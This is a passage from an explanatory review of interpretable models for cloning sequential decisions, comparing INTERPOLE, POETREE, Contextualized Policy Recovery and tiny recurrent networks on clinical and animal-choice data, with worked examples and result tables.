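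$$\frac{a_i}{a_i + \beta}$$

and then maps the result back. With $\beta = 0.3$, a coordinate with a variance of 3 keeps 91% of its value, while one with a variance of 0.03 keeps 9%. The method thus suppresses variation that was rare in the demonstrations.

| Task with noisy observations | Unchanged clone | Steering | Smoothing the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 40% | 52% | 58% |
| Transport | 37% | 41% | 56% |
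| Can | 55% | 62% | 57% |
| Coffee | 67% | 73% | 61% |

Steering helped on all four tasks, though simply averaging recent actions helped more on two of them. Without noise, however, steering lowered success on Transport from 45% to 36%.

Lee's method never assigns a meaning to any coordinate, so an intervention can improve a clone's behaviour without anyone understanding its internal state. Lee also points out that a vector can look typical of the expert and still be wrong for the current stage of the task. A similar method for the corridor would face this problem. If noise turned a remembered left majority into a right majority, the new state would be just as typical of the expert's runs as the correct one, and the method would have no basis for changing it back.

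## Cloning models built to be read

A designer can also decide before training what a clone's memory will represent. Hüyük and colleagues did this with INTERPOLE, an alternative to recurrent cloning that learns from the same kind of records and predicts the same actions. Its hidden state is a list of probabilities for named medical conditions, which it updates with Bayes' rule.

### A doctor's belief as the hidden state

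For the Alzheimer's clinic, the named states are normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. The belief update is standard, except that the transition probabilities $T$ and the observation probabilities $O$ represent the doctor's own assumptions about how the disease progresses and how reliable the tests are. These assumptions can be wrong, so the model can represent a doctor who trusts a test too much.

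To get from beliefs to actions, each action $a$ has a *mean vector* $\mu_a$ with one number per state, and

$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_{a'} \rVert^2}}.$$

The doctor is most likely to take the action whose mean vector is nearest to the belief. If $\eta$ is zero, the doctor acts at random, and if $\eta$ is very large, the doctor always takes that action.

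Suppose a doctor starts with probabilities of 0.6 for healthy, 0.3 for mildly impaired and 0.1 for demented. The patient then gets a middling score, which the doctor thinks has a probability of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 in the three conditions. If we ignore any change since the last visit, multiplying the starting probabilities by the score's probabilities gives 0.12, 0.21 and 0.03, and dividing these by their sum gives a new belief of 0.33, 0.58 and 0.08.

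If the mean vector is (0, 1, 0) for ordering a scan and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for not ordering one, the log-odds of a scan simplify to $\eta\,(3\,b_{\text{mild}} - 1.5)$. The doctor therefore usually scans when mild impairment is more likely than not.

| Healthy | Mildly impaired | Demented | Probability of a scan ($\eta = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
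| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.005 |

An auditor would want to distinguish the cases in the last two rows. The doctor skips the scan in both, but the belief shows whether the patient seemed certainly well or certainly ill.

### Fitting beliefs and decisions together

The records contain neither the patients' true conditions nor the doctor's beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues therefore use a variant of *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for models with unobserved variables:

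1. Start with random values for $T$, $O$, the initial belief and the mean vectors.
2. Using the current values, calculate how probable each condition was at each visit, given the patient's whole record.
3. Adjust the values so that the recorded actions and test results become more probable, averaging over the conditions with the probabilities from step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no adjustment helps.

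Step 2 uses both earlier and later visits, but in the model, the doctor's belief at each visit is based only on what had happened by then. Step 3 uses backpropagation through time because each belief depends on the ones before it.

$T$ and $O$ affect the probability of both the test results and the actions. The test results pull the estimates towards the test's real reliability, while the actions pull them towards whatever the doctor assumes. A rival method in the same study fits $T$ and $O$ to the test results alone, then holds them fixed while fitting the decision rule.

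Hüyük and colleagues describe the doctor with mean vectors rather than a reward. They show that with a reward, calculating a single adjustment would be at least as hard as solving a POMDP.

### Recovering a biased doctor's threshold

In the simulation of a biased doctor described earlier, INTERPOLE correctly put the threshold for stopping at about 90%, while the rival method put it at about 70%. The test misses the disease 40% of the time, but the doctor thinks it misses only 20%, so a negative result triples the doctor's odds that the patient is healthy when it should only multiply them by 1.5.

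Both accounts predict that the doctor stops after two negative results, but they differ on longer sequences. A positive result halves the doctor's odds on healthy, when it should multiply them by two thirds. Suppose the doctor starts from even odds and the results are positive, negative, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative. The doctor's odds are then about 10 to 1, or 91%, so the doctor stops. The correct odds are only 1.5 to 1, or 60%, so a reasoner with a 70% threshold would order another test. With enough varied records, the actions can therefore reveal the doctor's mistake.

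A recurrent clone predicted when the doctor would stop about as well as INTERPOLE did, with an average error of 2.22 steps compared with 2.14. But its probabilities for each action were much further from the doctor's than INTERPOLE's were.

In this experiment, Hüyük and colleagues gave INTERPOLE the correct transition probabilities, the value of $\eta$ and the doctor's initial belief. They had found that different combinations of initial belief and test reliability could otherwise fit equally well. A hospital would not know any of these values, so it could be left with several explanations of the same doctor's behaviour.

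### Results on real patients

The Alzheimer's database has 1,737 patients. After removing visits with no cognitive score or with a gap of a year or more, Hüyük and colleagues were left with 1,626 patients, typically with three consecutive visits. They measured predictions in two ways. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The *ROC area* is the chance that a randomly chosen visit with a scan gets a higher predicted probability than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

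| Model | Brier score | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent clone (LSTM) | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.05 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.17 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.04 |
| Rival that fits the test results first | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.54 ± 0.07 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from records | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.05 |

INTERPOLE and the recurrent clone are indistinguishable here, but neither predicts well. If 80% of visits led to a scan, predicting 0.8 every time would give a Brier score of 0.16, slightly better than 0.17. Patients also have about three visits each, which leaves little history for a memory to use.

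The estimated beliefs allow calculations that are impossible with a plain clone. Hüyük and colleagues looked for patients who did not get a scan when the model predicted that one was likely, and whose later scan led to a near-certain diagnosis. They found this apparent delay in 6.5% of patients. They also estimated that 19% of scans were uninformative, because no possible result would have changed the belief much. Both figures depend on the estimated beliefs, which nobody could check against the doctors' own.

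### Trees that change with the patient's history

Pace and colleagues object that INTERPOLE leaves unclear how a new observation affects the decision. Their model, POETREE, is a decision tree, a form that doctors know from clinical guidelines. At each branching point it calculates the probability of going right,

$$p = \sigma(w^\top z_t + v^\top h_t + c),$$

from the new observations $z_t$ and a vector $h_t$ that summarises earlier visits. Each leaf gives the action probabilities, the next summary vector and a prediction of the patient's next observations. Training starts with two leaves and splits them one at a time, keeping a split only if it improves predictions on held-out records.

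To make the tree readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the largest weight at each branching point, which leaves a threshold on one measurement. The summary vector is already fixed when a visit begins, so it only shifts the thresholds. This gives each patient a separate small tree for each visit. After a diagnosis of dementia, for example, the tree recommends no more scans unless the patient unexpectedly improves. But the numbers in the summary vector have no labelled meaning, so a doctor can see how the patient's history changed the rule but not what information about that history the vector holds.

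Five British clinicians scored how well they could understand each model's decisions. The last column refers to a simulated doctor who treats a patient whenever any of the last three tests was positive.

| Model | Understandable (out of 10) | ROC area, scans | ROC area, simulated doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 9.3 | 0.53 | not reported |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
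| Recurrent clone | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

INTERPOLE's 0.44 is worse than guessing and far below the 0.60 its designers reported on almost the same patients, so its performance may depend heavily on the fitting procedure.

The simulated doctor's rule is simple, but it does not depend on the probability of illness, so a belief over "healthy" and "ill" cannot express it exactly. INTERPOLE could follow the rule with four other states, which record whether the last positive test was the current one, one test ago, two tests ago, or earlier. Each new result would then determine the state with certainty. However, someone has to choose the states before knowing how the doctor decides.

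Pace and colleagues also argue that INTERPOLE cannot represent a doctor who stops scanning once dementia is certain, because the beliefs that lead to "no scan" would have to form separate regions. The worked example above is a counterexample, since its single boundary, at a 50% probability of mild impairment, puts patients who are certainly healthy and those who certainly have dementia on the same side. The version they fitted may still not have learned such a boundary.

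### A new linear rule at every visit

Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, let a recurrent network write a simple model instead of making the decision itself. The network reads the history before the current visit and outputs a set of weights $\theta_t$. The decision is then a logistic regression on the current observation:

$$\text{log-odds}(a_t) = \theta_t^\top x_t, \qquad \theta_t = g(x_1, a_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

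The weights show how much each current measurement counts for this patient at this visit, but the network $g$ that determines them remains a black box.

This explains more when more of the decision depends on the current observation. In the corridor task, the walker sees the same junction after every flash sequence. The rule might be "log-odds of left = 5" after a left majority and "log-odds of left = −5" after a right majority. Both rules are readable, but they show none of the remembering and comparing of flashes that determined the number.

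The method is more informative when current measurements matter. Deuschel and colleagues applied it to antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 intensive care patients. The weights formed clear groups, depending mainly on whether the patient had received antibiotics at the previous step. For patients already on antibiotics, they found that a high creatinine level made continuing less likely. High creatinine can indicate kidney damage, a possible side effect of the drugs, so they suggest that doctors' concern shifts from treating the infection to limiting harm.

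That is a plausible medical explanation, but the researchers inferred it from the weights and did not ask the doctors. The strong effect of the previous prescription is also ambiguous. Antibiotic courses rarely last less than five days, so doctors have good reason to continue them, but a clone that just repeats the last action would show the same effect.

In a second version, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the current observation and all past observations and actions. Deuschel and colleagues call this globally interpretable because each observation has an exact linear effect. However, a network computes most of these weights from earlier observations. If an early test result had been different, many later weights would also have changed, so the weight on that result doesn't measure its full effect on the decision.

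### Does readability cost accuracy?

Deuschel and colleagues compared ROC areas for the two medical tasks. They took the figures for INTERPOLE and POETREE from the earlier papers.

| Model | Scans | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.60 or 0.44 | 0.65 |
| POETREE | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery, global version | 0.72 | 0.79–0.80 |
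| Recurrent clones | 0.71–0.72 | 0.83–0.84 |

INTERPOLE and POETREE both do worse on scans than plain logistic regression, which is easier to read than either. They also do much worse than the recurrent clones, although their designers reported little or no loss of accuracy.

Comparing the recurrent clones helps explain part of this discrepancy. Pace and colleagues' recurrent clone scored 0.59 on scans and 0.67 on antibiotics, whereas Deuschel and colleagues' clones scored about 0.72 and 0.83. These clones have no readable part, so a different readable design cannot account for the improvement. Differences in data preparation or training probably also account for much of the gap between POETREE and Contextualized Policy Recovery. Within each study, the readable model came close to the recurrent clone or slightly beat it, but that comparison is informative only if the recurrent clone was well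 trained.

Of these designs, Contextualized Policy Recovery comes closest to matching the best recurrent clones, but it also leaves the largest share of its memory unexplained. There is no good evidence that INTERPOLE, in which every part of the memory has a name, can match a strong recurrent clone on real records.

### An explicit measure of uncertainty

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* names only two parts of the memory, an estimate and its uncertainty. The policy learns from rewards, not demonstrations. In the test task, each run has a hidden value of +1 or −1, which the agent observes through noise whose strength varies from run to run. The agent can guess the value at any time, for a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It can also wait for another observation, for a reward of −0.05.

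The policy that represented uncertainty separately scored 0.919 on average, compared with 0.924 for a policy with an ordinary recurrent summary and 0.909 for one without memory. When the noise was stronger than in training, the scores were 0.650, 0.643 and 0.630, in the same order. With three training runs per policy, the differences between the two recurrent designs are within the error bars. Representing uncertainty separately therefore did little harm to performance on this task, but the policy without memory did nearly as well, so the task is a weak test of what a memory can hold.

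One variant also trained the two parts to match the correct mean and variance, which should make their labels more accurate. It earned less under the stronger noise, at 0.634.

### Networks small enough to plot

Psychologists and neuroscientists also clone behaviour, but to explain it rather than automate it. They fit recurrent networks to the choices of people and animals, then study the networks. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) used the tiny networks mentioned earlier, which are GRUs with as few as one to four units. In one task, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options that are rewarded 70% and 30% of the time, and these probabilities swap without warning. The network receives each choice and its outcome and predicts the next choice.

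In a network with one unit, the log-odds $L$ of choosing the first option determine the entire hidden state. The researchers can therefore describe everything the memory does by plotting the change in $L$ against its current value, with one curve for each combination of choice and reward.

Such a plot would have revealed the leaky counter in the corridor, which keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and turns the wrong way only on longer runs. A blank step doesn't change the log-odds of a left turn for a perfect counter, but it changes them by $-0.1L$ for the leaky one. The plot would show this as a sloping line even if the clone never receives a fourth flash.

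For networks with two units, the researchers draw arrows on a plane instead. For one monkey, the arrows showed that the value of an unrewarded choice drifted towards the value of the other option. In standard models, it drifts towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues then added the new rule to a standard model without a neural network. This model predicted the monkey's choices better than one with the usual rule, and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is a strong test of an interpretation, because it has to predict choices by itself.

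The tiny networks predicted animals' choices better than more than 30 existing models. Two units were enough for the monkeys and four for mice in a harder task, and larger networks did no better. Although these networks have little memory, their rules are not so simple, because a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while the standard models have 2 to 10 parameters.

The networks have more weights than the standard models, so they need more data. They needed between 500 and 3,000 choices per subject to beat the standard models, and most human experiments record far fewer. Ji-An and colleagues therefore first trained a large network on all subjects, then trained a small one to reproduce its probabilities for a single subject. In a mouse task, this reduced the requirement from 3,000 choices to 350. Radmard and colleagues instead fitted a flexible statistical model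 to the recorded behaviour and trained their networks on data generated from it. In both cases the network is trained to imitate another model of the subject, so it can reproduce that model's mistakes.

The best networks fitted to human behaviour had 5 to 20 units, even though the tasks offered only a few options. With that many units, the researchers could no longer plot the whole state, so they used linear regressions to approximate how it changed.

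*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy a model loses when its memory is small. The 1,392 participants chose between two slot machines after seeing four payouts. The pseudo-$R^2$ in the table is 0 for a model that uses only how often people choose each side, and 1 for perfect prediction. The last column is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to people's actual choices.

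| Model | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Probability of actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic model | 0.217 | 0.58 |
| GRU with two units | 0.312 | 0.62 |
| Full-size GRU | 0.372 | 0.65 |
| Best network (self-attention) | 0.385 | 0.65 |

The two-unit network achieves about 60% of the full GRU's improvement over the standard model. This comparison does not apply directly to Ji-An and colleagues' results, because here a single network modelled all participants, with each person's identity as an extra input.

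Every network in this study also predicted choices less accurately when participants had six choices left than when they had one. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that people explore partly at random, although unmeasured influences such as attention could also contribute. If some choices are random, even a perfect model of the person would not predict them. The accuracy of a strong black-box clone is therefore a better benchmark for a readable model than 100% accuracy.

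### Making memory expensive

*Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) penalises the network for carrying information from one step to the next, instead of limiting the number of units. The network should then keep something in memory only if this improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Li and colleagues put a similar penalty on their discrete codes, but here the goal is a memory that people can read. The method recovered the form of known models from choices simulated with them. When fitted to the choices of real rats, it produced simple models that make testable predictions about the brain.

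*Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* later applied the method to people performing a complex task with hidden structure. Jain (2025) extended it by fitting a single network to both the choices of mice and recordings of their dopamine, using the same hidden variables to account for both. The recordings provide a further check on an interpretation, since a variable that fits the choices for the wrong reasons may not fit the dopamine.

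A penalty on memory favours the distinctions that matter for predicting actions. A strong enough penalty would reduce a corridor clone's memory to the majority side, which is easy to read but leaves out how strong the evidence was.

*Low dimensional latent structure underlying the choices of mice* describes a method that falls between a standard model and a neural network. The researchers replaced parts of a simple model with more flexible ones, one at a time, and where they could, translated what the new parts had learned back into simple terms. In more than 300,000 choices by 139 mice, they found that the animals' engagement fluctuated continually, and that the mice learned and forgot differently for chosen and unchosen options.

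### Readable but wrong

People can find a readable model persuasive even when it is wrong. In the survey of nine clinicians, all nine preferred the estimated beliefs to the raw record, but they were judging only which form best expressed a hypothesis that Hüyük and colleagues had already stated. The survey did not test whether the beliefs were accurate.

One of the nine called that hypothesis false. The beliefs suggested that an MRI scan had revealed the patient's mild impairment. This clinician replied that the cognitive scores had already shown the impairment, and that doctors order these scans mainly to rule out other causes, such as conditions that need surgery. INTERPOLE had no state for "something else is wrong", so it could not have represented this reason. The same clinician did like the triangular diagrams of the beliefs.

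Another clinician pointed out that mild impairment and dementia are points on a continuum of cognitive decline. The triangular diagram also made it look as if a patient could go directly from healthy to demented.

Hüyük and colleagues respond to the objection that they assume the states by saying that they model how doctors reason, not the disease itself. Doctors think in terms of these diagnoses, and the medical literature defines them clearly, so a model that uses the same terms is easier for doctors to understand. This is a good reason to use familiar states, but it isn't evidence that a particular decision depended on them. They also reply that INTERPOLE describes only how someone effectively behaves. That claim is easier to defend but less useful to an auditor who wants to know the doctor's reasons.

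### Named states and images

INTERPOLE as described needs a table with the probability of each observation in each state after each action. The Alzheimer's task has 12 observations, 3 states and 2 actions, so its table has 72 entries. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels can take $2^{100}$ values, about $10^{30}$. Hüyük and colleagues note that the method can be extended to continuous observations, but someone would still have to model how each named state produces images.

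*Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Lanier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy made of two networks. The first predicts named quantities, such as position and velocity, from recent images, and the second chooses the action from those predictions. The designers can also add unnamed numbers to carry information the named ones miss. On six simulated control tasks, the version without unnamed numbers usually learned faster than a network that chose actions directly from images, and adding unnamed numbers typically helped little.

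The method needs the true values of the named quantities during training. A simulator can supply these, but the clinic's records cannot, because nobody observed the patients' true conditions. The method also uses rewards to train both networks, so a number labelled "velocity" may come to carry other information that helps the policy. A named state therefore needs the same tests as an unnamed one.
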